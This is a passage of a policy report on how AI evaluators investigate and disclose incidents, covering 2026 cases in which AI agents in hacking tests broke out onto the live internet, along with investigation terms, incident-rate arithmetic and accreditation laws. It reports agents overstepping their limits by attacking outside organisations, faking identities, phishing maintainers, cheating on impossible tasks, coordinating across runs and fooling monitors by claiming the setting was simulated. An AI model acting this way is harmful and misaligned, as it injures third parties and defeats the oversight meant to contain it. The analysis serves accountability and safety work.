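In the United States, lawyers often hire the forensic firm on the breached company's behalf. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared because a lawsuit is expected. If either applies, the company can usually withhold the investigator's report from the people suing it. The protection covers the report but not the underlying facts, so the company cannot hide the date of an intrusion by telling its lawyer.

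*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people involved in responding to breaches, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators. It found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend security improvements, restricted their direct contact with the client's staff and limited who could see their conclusions. Sometimes they asked investigators not to write a report. Some lawyers also preferred forensic firms that did not already know the client's network, because hiring the client's usual security supplier could make the work look like ordinary business rather than legal preparation.

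Court rulings encouraged these habits. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give Mandiant's report on its 2019 breach to customers who were suing the bank. Capital One's lawyers had directed the work, but the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for such services and would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, several regulators and its accountant. A cautious lawyer would see the ruling as a reason to share less and write less.

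The retailer Target had more success by running two investigations after its 2013 breach. One team from the telecoms company Verizon worked for the card brands, and another advised Target's lawyers. In 2015 a court let Target withhold most of the second team's work. Running two investigations keeps a factual report available to outsiders, but the company pays for both, and the franker analysis may be in the report it withholds.

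The interviews cannot show how often lawyers' instructions led to another breach, because companies that learned little from an investigation rarely say so publicly. They do describe a direct way this can happen, which is that engineers cannot carry out an investigator's recommendations if they never receive them. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a separate confidentiality protection for incident investigations that would not depend on having a lawyer in charge. In return, companies would have to disclose specified forensic evidence.

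An evaluator and client can do something similar by contract. Their lawyers can keep legal advice private while the investigator writes a separate factual record of times, systems, commands and settings, which goes to both parties and the victim. The investigator also needs permission to recommend repairs directly to the engineers. The record will help a claimant, as some lawyers will object, but so would the logs, and a victim needs much of the same information to secure its systems.

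### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

OpenAI itself led the investigation of its models' attack on Hugging Face, with oversight from its Safety and Security Committee. It had worked since the early days with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models did in its own network and elsewhere (OpenAI, 2026). Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behaviour. OpenAI promised that METR and Redwood would publish their findings and the terms of their engagements, but made no such promise about CrowdStrike.

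OpenAI had run the hacking test itself, so no contracted evaluator was at fault. The terms are still a useful model because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes them in unusual detail.

**Time and payment.** Two METR employees and one person from Redwood, under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31, but OpenAI invited them back in early and mid-August to settle questions about the data and fill gaps they had pointed out in earlier drafts. They published on August 26, four weeks after agreeing the terms. METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but the investigation depended on free use of OpenAI's models, which METR estimates was worth about $400,000.

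The parties agreed that the investigation would cover seven questions, including what the agents did and whether they tried to conceal it. Six resembled questions that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, and METR found that many of the test's tasks were impossible to complete as intended, which pushed agents towards cheating. But its answer could also shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

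OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to a software store involved in the incident that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. METR could confirm the end date from the transcripts, but checking the start date was out of scope. The period left out unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May, and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs, as well as the extent of the security damage. Readers can therefore learn a lot from METR about how the agents behaved in that period, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

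The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would tend to leave out agents that did not attack, so the transcripts cannot show how common attacking was. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the main message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing the total to about 1,300.

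METR tested whether this larger set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that agents in the set had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The method takes little effort, and any investigator can copy it. If 3 per cent of messages had no matching transcript, the chance that a random 100 would include none of them is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. An investigator who traces all 100 can therefore be fairly confident that less than 3 per cent of messages lack a transcript.

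The check works only if the list being sampled is complete. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the messages agents had passed through the same software. METR's understanding was consistent with this, but METR had not investigated the figure carefully. OpenAI also attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction.

Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model had made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR warned that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that it could not rule out deliberate deception. In one case the model did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious. Anthropic found a related weakness when it tested some of its own automated monitors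 on the Irregular incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated.

This resembles the self-review threat, although the reviewer is software. Using a different developer's model would remove the most obvious problem, but sending it confidential transcripts might be hard to arrange, and it could miss some of the same failures. People can at least read a random sample in full and compare their findings with the software's.

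OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report, apart from a high-level description of the scope and terms. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so METR paraphrased others. The private version for OpenAI had more than 100.

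The statement is better than silent editing, though readers have to trust METR's view of what was important. OpenAI also commented on matters besides confidentiality, and METR changed some of the emphasis and tone as a result. As with its risk report earlier in the year, METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its relations with developers had influenced the drafting, in this case because it did not want to discourage others from inviting investigators in.

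### METR's review of the Anthropic incidents

Anthropic offered METR broader terms for the incidents in Irregular's test environment. It was still planning the review on August 31 and announced a signed agreement in September. The agreement covered all four incidents and ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who had permission to share confidential information. Anthropic also published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident for others to analyse, so outsiders can check at least part of whatever METR concludes.

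METR had not published a report on these incidents by early December 2026. If the work began in September and took eight weeks, it would have ended in November, but the start date is not public and the parties could have extended the work. The delay alone does not suggest a problem, since METR needed four weeks for a much narrower investigation at OpenAI. But the only public explanations of what happened at Irregular are still the companies' own.

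METR has published other work on Anthropic in the meantime, under quite different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. If the incident report comes out under terms like the assessment's, readers might learn METR's conclusions without being able to judge the reasons for them.

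The two organisations have also grown closer since signing the agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting access similar to that of employees. It said evaluators must be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace.

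The commentator Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants, because its staff have social ties to people at AI companies. This concern would apply to some METR staff more than others. A more specific difficulty is that METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. If the incidents show that those reports understated a danger, METR will have to decide whether its own reviews should have caught it. Staff who worked on none of the reviews could handle that question.

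Anthropic's description of the agreement covers its own transcripts and employees but does not mention Irregular's settings or Irregular's correspondence with other developers. METR may have obtained these separately, but without them it would struggle to determine who left the internet connection open.

### Criteria for choosing an investigator

The evaluator and client should name an investigator, or at least agree on how to choose one, before testing begins. After an incident, each will have an idea of whom the evidence favours and will look for an investigator likely to agree. If they cannot settle on a name in advance, each can strike candidates from a short list until one is left.

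If a model tried to leave its test environment and failed, the evaluator and client can usually investigate together, provided that the people who built the environment do not decide why it nearly failed to contain the model. An outside investigator is worth paying for if the model entered a third party's system, if the evaluator and client disagree about the cause, or if the same fault affected several clients. In the last case, one investigator should examine the shared environment for all the clients, because separate investigators could each conclude that the fault was minor. The confidentiality terms should let that investigator report the total number of incidents.

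Anyone who designed, ran or approved the test should give evidence but take no part in reaching the conclusions. The investigator should answer the same questions about money and personal ties that a prospective evaluator would. A firm that hopes to replace the evaluator also has a conflict of interest, because a harsh report could win it the contract.

An investigation may need two firms to cover the necessary skills. A network forensics company can trace connections and stolen passwords but may know little about interpreting a model's reasoning, while an AI research group may have the opposite weakness. EconoTimes reported a related comment on METR's new access from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well. If two firms divide the work, someone has to make sure that neither leaves out the decisions that allowed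 the incident. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards, and no other outside investigator had a published brief to assess them.

The investigator, not the company under investigation, should decide whether to extend the period under review or follow evidence to related incidents. It should receive a complete list of the relevant runs, draw its own random sample from that list, and also search for suspicious runs. The parties can reasonably remove passwords, personal data and trade secrets from the published report, but they should not be able to stop the investigator from stating its conclusions, marking each removal or disclosing that the investigation ended early.

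If both parties paid a fixed fee into an account before testing started, neither could withhold payment over an unwelcome finding. The investigator could still hope for future work, so a client choosing between two competent investigators should prefer the one that needs that work less.

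## How to judge an evaluator's account of its own incident

Most people who rely on an evaluator never see the evidence an investigator sees. After an incident, they get a public post written within a few weeks by the organisation whose test went wrong. Even if every sentence in the post is true, it can leave out what a victim or another client needs to know.

These accounts have no standard format, and the closest official advice concerns ordinary test results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED) for an international network of government AI testing bodies, advises evaluators to be as open as they safely can. At a minimum, they should explain the purpose and method of a test, identify the model and its settings, state the limits of the results and disclose any conflicts of interest. They may withhold dangerous test material, ways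 of defeating a model's safeguards, and questions that would become useless if developers trained on them. None of these exceptions would justify leaving out a date or the number of organisations attacked.

AI agents act over many steps, which makes their incidents harder to describe than a single bad answer. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attack against an agent should record, including the agent's messages, tools, memory and degree of autonomy. They suggest that the same kind of description could also help when the agent is the attacker. They also note that nobody has settled what incident reports are for. An engineer reproducing an incident and a court assigning blame need different details.

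### Questions to ask of any account

A client, regulator or journalist needs less than either of them. Eight questions cover most of it.

1. How many incidents were there, and what did the evaluator count? It should give the number of runs, the number of separate actions and the number of organisations affected.
2. When did the fault begin, and when did the evaluator discover it, warn people and repair it? Dates let outsiders do their own arithmetic. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office used the company's dates to show that its earliest known incident had gone unnoticed for about three months.
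3. Who noticed the problem, and how? An evaluator whose own alarm went off was watching more closely than one that heard from a client. It should also explain where it then looked for similar incidents.
4. What happened to third parties? A statement about clients' systems doesn't answer this.
5. What caused the incident? The answer should include decisions that people made, as well as faulty settings and the model's behaviour.
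6. What will change, who is responsible for each change, and by when?
7. Has anyone outside checked the account, and how much could they see?
8. Which claims could a reader check? Useful material includes transcripts, the names of the models, and dates that another company can confirm.

It helps to note beside each claim how well established it is. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) does this for the attack on Hugging Face, marking each claim it takes from the companies' reports as preliminary while the investigation continues. Readers can treat a claim as better established when a second party confirms it from its own records.

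### Irregular's post of August 2026

Irregular didn't say how many incidents there were. It wrote of "a few interactions" and "a handful of cases", traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario, and argued that the developers' disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic had already described three incidents in three scenarios, with different victims. Irregular's own text also seems to describe more than one incident. It said it would mainly discuss "incident 1", apparently Anthropic's label for the attack on the company with the shared name, but it also mentioned a model that had reached a second website with a similar name and found credentials there. The owners of those systems suffered separate break-ins, even though one open connection may well explain them all.

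Irregular wrote that it had no evidence that any customer's systems had been breached or any customer's data leaked. Its customers are AI developers, so this statement doesn't cover the companies that the models attacked. Elsewhere in the post, Irregular acknowledged that models had extracted credentials and reached a production database, but it did not say how many organisations were affected. It added that the real domain lacked several common security practices. That helps explain why the attack needed little skill, but the domain's owner had never agreed to a security test.

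The only date in the post is July 30, when Anthropic publicly disclosed the incidents. Readers can't tell from the post when the connection was first open, when Irregular learned of the problem or when anyone warned the victims. Irregular also wrote that there were no active issues while its audit was still running. Both can be true, because closing a connection prevents new incidents but doesn't reveal old ones. Anthropic found the January break-in in July.

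Irregular also wrote confidently that the models believed they were in a simulation and that the incident revealed nothing notable about any model's behaviour. Anthropic had taken a similar position in July and later largely withdrew it. That position also suited Irregular's clients, who sell the models.

### What "fewer than 1 in 10,000" means

Irregular gave one figure, saying that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. In July, Anthropic reported six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, which seems to support Irregular's figure, though the two companies may have used quite different denominators.

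Anthropic's total of 141,006 is the number of evaluation runs it reviewed in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic uses tests from several sources, and all six runs involved Irregular's environment, so any runs of other tests in the total make the rate look lower. If a tenth of the total were runs of Irregular's tests, the rate among them would be about 1 in 2,350. For the rate among Anthropic's runs of Irregular's simulations to be below 1 in 10,000, more than 60,000 of the total would have to be Irregular's. Anthropic has not published the split.

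Irregular didn't say what counts as an advanced simulation. It presumably pooled several developers' runs and may have included runs in which the connection was closed and no model could have got out. It is also unclear whether Irregular counted runs or incidents. Counting Anthropic's three incidents instead of its six runs would give a rate of 1 in 47,000.

An incident rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Anthropic had identified seven runs by September, and its wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, which gives a rate of about 1 in 69 million. That figure means very little, because the search deliberately included many transcripts unrelated to hacking tests. A more useful rate would be the share of runs with an open connection that entered an outside system, calculated separately for each scenario.

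A low incident rate, even if accurate, is weak reassurance when a company runs thousands of simulations on each model. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator that ran 100,000 simulations would expect ten incidents.

### The critics, and what Irregular had in its favour

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported the reactions of three outsiders. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found a lot of "marketing spin" in the post and did not consider it a technical report. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, called it embarrassing and "full of excuses". Irregular had argued that ordinary monitoring tools can't distinguish a legitimate attack in a hacking test from an illegitimate one. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, thought Irregular should have solved that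 problem before it sold such tests.

Elze's point is hard to answer, because an evaluator that can't tell when a model has left the test has no basis for promising that the model will stay inside it. Korman's point is mostly a judgement about tone. Woodward's points are the most specific, and they vary in strength.

He was right that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. But he also thought Irregular contradicted itself by tracing the issue to one scenario and then linking internet access to many incidents at several organisations. Irregular's second statement seems to refer to the wider run of incidents that summer, including those at other testers. If so, the two statements are compatible.

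Woodward also counted three explanations for the clash of names: human oversight, a domain too obscure to find, and the general risk that someone registers a matching domain after the test is built. He argued that only one could be the real cause. But the first two can both be true, since a careless search is most likely to miss an obscure site, and Irregular offered the third as a lesson for the future. Woodward's practical objection is better, because rechecking names before every run, as Irregular proposed, helps mainly with new domains. If this domain existed all along, Irregular needed a better first check. Irregular could also have given the year the domain was registered without identifying its owner.

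His harshest criticism was that an outside reader could not falsify anything in the post. That is nearly right, because Irregular released no transcripts or logs and named no owners for its corrective steps. But readers could compare the post's single scenario with Anthropic's three, and Google cast doubt on Irregular's claim to have waited for all relevant customers when it confirmed its own incidents a month later.

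Press coverage also needs checking. The Record reported that Irregular's post contained nothing new, but the post included a rate of incidents and a second website, neither of which appears in the earlier accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Record also reported that Irregular did not say whether affected third parties had received notice. Irregular wrote twice that they had, so unless it added those sentences later, this criticism is mistaken. OpenAI had said the same on August 4. A fairer criticism is that Irregular did not say who gave the notice, when, or to how many organisations.

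Irregular called manual review insufficient "though still necessary" and then promised more of it. The Record also saw a possible contradiction in this, but Irregular's position is an ordinary one.

Irregular deserves some credit for publishing, since no AI incident law appears to have required it to. It admitted a human error in choosing the company name and described the scenario well enough for other test designers to avoid the same mistake. It disabled the evaluation, reviewed its logs, said it was setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions, and promised to share further findings where relevant. Confidentiality may explain some of the gaps in its account. Meta, which had no client to protect, said even less at the time. According to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Meta confirmed a breach of another organisation, promised a full retrospective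 and did not elaborate.

### The UK AI Security Institute's report

UK AISI published its *Incident Report* on August 4, about ten days before Irregular published its account. The report describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on two simulated networks, using seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI explained that these were not 19 separate incidents, because most came from one agent's sustained effort. Because AISI reported the number of runs, actions and models, readers can choose the count that suits their question.

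In the worst run, Mythos 5 attacked a public software project that had no connection to the test. It submitted malicious code, invented people to endorse it and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. When a GitHub user warned that the code was malware, the model rewrote the code's history and arranged more fake endorsements, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. A maintainer refused the change. Agents in supposedly separate runs also found one another's messages on GitHub and shared accounts.

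AISI's security staff noticed on the morning of July 28 that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within about an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25. AISI admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages, and began scanning about 40,000 older ones.

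AISI was slower to tell a developer than Irregular, which had taken two days to notify OpenAI. OpenAI says it heard from AISI on August 3, six days after the alarm and one day before publication. Neither AISI's web post nor OpenAI's account gives the date Anthropic heard.

The statement on harm also needs careful reading. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it noted that some actions had a limited effect. Its web post mentions that a suspicious member of the public opened the malicious code inside a sealed environment. A diagram from the longer technical report, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), shows that the agent briefly had access to that environment. The person's precautions worked, so "no harm" is defensible, but someone who read only the web post would underestimate how far the attack got.

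AISI was fairly hard on itself about the causes. It said it had deliberately left internet access open and had been too slow to reconsider that choice as models improved. Some faulty prompts led the agent to treat going out of bounds as the only way to solve the task, and nobody had told it not to use the internet against outsiders. Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network, and thought the attacks were entirely predictable given that AISI had also switched off the developers' safeguards.

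AISI gave a more favourable account of itself when it wrote that a controlled evaluation had found "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". The test was meant to measure hacking skill, and AISI had lost control of it by the time the model was emailing strangers.

The August report promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable, but the web post gave no deadlines and did not name anyone responsible for these changes. On October 1, UK AISI published an update on the security changes. The government department that oversees AISI did not immediately answer The Record's question about whether anyone had contacted the police. The developers and Irregular had not answered that question either.

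### AISI's follow-up experiments

In August, AISI could not say whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find out. Long tests summarise the model's earlier work to stay within the amount of text it can handle. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns on a simulated internet, and separately asked it whether the attack would be harmful.

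After about four added facts, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would hurt real people and was out of scope, but with 16 added facts it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions. A rule in the original instructions might have worked better than one in a summary. A model may also behave differently if it suspects a simulation, which is why the researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons.

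This strengthens AISI's account of the model's part in the incident and corrects any impression that an honest mistake about the setting explains the model's behavior. It adds little about AISI's own decisions. Järviniemi and colleagues worked closely with Anthropic and report that AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR for the independent review promised in August.

The table applies the eight questions to the two August accounts.

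| Question | Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | No total, and several break-ins treated as one issue | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Dates | July 30 only | Activity July 25–28, detection July 28 |
| Detection | "As part of our review", after work with a customer | Its own alarm, up to three days late |
| Third parties | Notified, but no number or dates | Notified, with most effects described |
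| Cause | Unintended internet access and a shared name | Deliberate internet access, faulty prompts and weak monitoring |
| Corrective steps | Listed without owners or deadlines | Listed without owners or deadlines, with an update in October |
| Outside review | None mentioned | Promised from METR, scope undecided |
| Checkable claims | Few | Models and counts, partly confirmed by OpenAI |

### Why AISI may have disclosed more

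Public funding is the obvious explanation. AISI has no paying clients to lose, and it attributed almost all of the unsanctioned actions to a model from one named developer, Anthropic. But Country News reported that AISI gets access to advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers, so Anthropic could in principle have made its work harder. AISI also had something to gain, because evidence that models are dangerous supports the case for a government body that tests them.

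AISI's incident was also milder. The attacks it reported failed, while models in Irregular's environment got into real companies' databases and deleted records. An evaluator with less reason to fear claims can write more. AISI also had nearly sole control of the information, since it ran the test and held the transcripts for both developers' models. Irregular needed information from its clients and may have needed their permission to publish it.

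Publication policy might matter as much as any of these. AISI routinely publishes its methods and findings, and a week before the alarm it had published a post on models cheating in its own tests. An organisation that does this probably finds it easier to publish an embarrassing report, whoever funds it.

Two cases can't separate these four explanations, because AISI had public money, a milder incident, more control of the facts and a habit of publishing, while Irregular apparently had none of them. Anthropic's July account helps a little. Anthropic is a private company and the break-ins were serious, but the account still gave dates, run counts and descriptions of the harm, so neither public funding nor mild harm is necessary for a detailed report. However, Anthropic is a developer with no client to please, and it shared responsibility with a supplier.

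A better test would compare evaluators that differ in only one respect, such as a private firm with a mild incident and full control of its records, or a public institute whose test had done serious damage. Researchers who study auditors can make such comparisons using hundreds of restated accounts, but only a handful of incidents involving AI evaluators are known, all from organisations that eventually disclosed something about them.

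## Accrediting AI evaluators and penalising concealment

Irregular and AISI each decided for themselves what to publish about their incidents, because neither needed anyone's approval to test AI models. Accreditation could change that. To accredit an evaluator, an oversight body formally recognises it as competent and independent enough for a type of work. An evaluator that needs accreditation to win contracts would risk losing both by hiding a failure, even if its clients would rather not know about it.

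CalMatters reported in October 2026 that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. In the US, three states passed laws on third-party audits that year, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors. Most of these measures cover who may evaluate and what the developer must do, and few deal with an evaluator's own mistakes.

### What an accreditation scheme has to decide

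Entry criteria can require people to pass exams, or firms to pass a check of their procedures and past work. Exams go out of date quickly in a field where methods change every few months, and asking for a long record favours established firms. For the tests that went wrong in 2026, a practical demonstration would have been more useful than either. An applicant could show an assessor that its test network is sealed and that an alarm goes off when a model leaves it.

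Independence rules have to separate ties that disqualify an evaluator from ties that it need only disclose. Under the accountants' international code, if a listed company provides more than 15 per cent of its auditor's total fees for two years running, an accountant from outside the firm must review the audit, and after five such years the auditor must normally resign. An AI evaluator with four equal clients would exceed that limit with each of them, at 25 per cent of its income. A scheme for AI would need a higher limit at first, or a source of money other than the developers.

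In an inspection, the oversight body reviews finished work without waiting for a complaint. The US audit regulator inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. An inspector of AI evaluators would mainly need to read logs. Suppose a firm carries out 40 engagements a year and has concealed an incident in one of them. An inspector who reads the complete logs of four engagements, chosen at random, has a 10 per cent chance of including that one. If a fault in a shared environment had caused incidents in five of the 40, the chance of including at least one of them would be about 43 per cent. Random inspection is therefore more likely to expose a faulty environment that affects several engagements than a single bad run.

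Some accredited organisations already have a duty to report their own failures. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, a laboratory that finds it has departed from its procedures must work out how this affected earlier results and, where necessary, notify the customer and recall the work. For example, if it discovers that an instrument was badly calibrated, it must check the earlier results as well as recalibrate the instrument. This duty would suit missed failures in AI evaluation well, but because it is owed to the customer, it would not have produced a warning for the companies that AI models attacked in 2026.

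The scheme also needs sanctions milder than permanent removal, such as extra inspections, a fine, or suspension from hacking tests while the firm continues with other work. If permanent removal is the only sanction and the field has few evaluators, the oversight body will hesitate to use it.

### How penetration testers are accredited

CREST, a non-profit body founded in Britain in 2006, accredits security testing companies and certifies individual testers by exam. An applicant company submits its procedures for testing and for protecting clients' data, and agrees to a code of conduct. Most clients can hire a tester without CREST accreditation, so much of the pressure to get accredited comes from buyers who require it, such as the Bank of England, which accepts only accredited firms for its programme of simulated attacks on banks.

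Enforcement depends largely on complaints. Someone reports a company or tester, CREST investigates, and the most serious outcome is the loss of membership or certification. An expelled company can still sell tests to clients who don't ask for CREST membership. CREST opened an investigation after notes on its exams appeared online in 2020, along with training material from NCC Group, a large member firm. A complaints system is less useful when only the tester knows about a failure, because nobody else can complain.

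The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, works through the client. Regulators designate banks and other financial companies that must undergo a realistic simulated attack, normally at least every three years. These companies may use only testers who meet five requirements:

- they have the highest suitability and reputation;
- they have the technical and organisational ability, including expertise in threat intelligence and simulated attacks;
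- an accreditation body in an EU country has certified them, or they follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework;
- they provide independent assurance, or an audit report, on how they manage the risks of the test, including redress for the client's business risks;
- they carry full professional indemnity insurance, including cover for misconduct and negligence.

More detailed EU rules from 2025 also require an external tester to supply at least five references and to have a team leader with at least five years' experience.

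None of the five requirements obliges testers to report their own mistakes. DORA regulates the bank, so a tester that breaks the rules mainly risks losing its contract and the chance of further work. Hiding a failure is still difficult because a test manager from the authority follows each test from planning to completion, whereas AI evaluation has no comparable observer.

### The laws in California, Illinois and Virginia

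On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws that work together. The first, SB 813, creates a category of "independent verification organization" (IVO), an AI auditor that the state recognises as expert in assessing risk. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop application requirements, criteria for recognition and procedures for suspension by January 1, 2028. It doesn't require the agency to have recognised any IVOs by then, although Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that the state must certify them by that date.

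The criteria must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment. An IVO may accept payment from that company at reasonable market rates, but no payment may depend on the results. This payment rule is close to the policy that Apollo Research already follows, and it does not remove the incentive to please a company in the hope of a renewed contract. Developers are not required to hire an IVO.

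SB 813 does not require an IVO to report its own testing incidents or missed failures. The IVO's annual report covers its methods, changes in its governance and funding, and changes to the information in its application. The agency's suspension procedures must include ways to consider misrepresentations in audit reports, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity or competence. An IVO that hid an incident could lose its status on several of these grounds, but one that reported an incident promptly could also lose it, because a cybersecurity lapse counts whether or not the IVO discloses it and the act gives no credit for disclosure.

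The agency could fix much of this without a new law. It decides what an applicant must submit, so it could require a list of past incidents. An IVO would then have to update that list every year, and leaving something out would be a misrepresentation. A yearly update is far too slow to help a victim, but it would make concealing an incident riskier for the evaluator.

The second law, AB 1405, is stricter. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. A registered auditor may not retaliate against employees who engage in specified whistleblowing, which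 fills part of the gap that SB 53 leaves for evaluators' staff.

AB 1405 also bars an auditor from seeking or negotiating a job with a company while taking part in its audit. This rule would have kept the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic from working on a covered audit of the company. An earlier version of the bill would have required a 12-month gap between auditing a company and working for it, whichever came first. The enacted version instead has a general ban on relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair independence.

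Irregular's hacking tests might not have fallen under either law. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems that an AI developer needs to comply with state law. A test of how well a model can break into a network measures the model's abilities, and a developer may commission it only for its own information. If the agency applies the same definition to the registry, a firm could run such tests without registering. The working groups that will advise on the criteria could recommend covering any evaluator that runs models with reduced safeguards, whatever the purpose of the test.

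Of the three states, only Illinois makes audits compulsory. Its SB 315 requires developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists what the Illinois audit report must contain: the developer's compliance and any material deviations, the people who carried out the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods and evidence, and the lead auditor's signature. State officials can see the full report, and the developer must publish a summary.

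That list does not include the auditor's own errors. The signature is still useful because it makes a named person answerable for the results. An Illinois bill passed in May takes effect the following January unless it names another date, so the first compulsory audits had probably not begun by December 2026.

Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that HB 797 directs a legislative commission to make recommendations, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and gave input on the bills in Illinois and California.

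### The White House accord and proposals for federal law

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A developer monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors oversees all of it. One aim is to keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding.

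The companies later agreed to deadlines of December 31, 2026, for hiring an external auditor and a month after that for having minimum internal standards for technical controls in place. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. No evaluator signed the accord, so it can't oblige evaluators to disclose anything.

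Two people who sell audits have called for stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers if accreditation became compulsory. Another auditor makes a related argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. Both have a financial interest in stricter rules, but Desai's main complaint is easy to check against the accord, and lax entry requirements do reward auditors who do the least work for the fee.

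In June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a stronger proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft with no legal force. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verification organisations, set their qualifications and conflict rules, and discipline or suspend those that broke the act. Large developers would have to hire a licensed organisation twice a year and give it unredacted records. The Assembly committee's summary of the draft includes no duty for these organisations to report their own incidents, though the Center could add one to its standards of practice.

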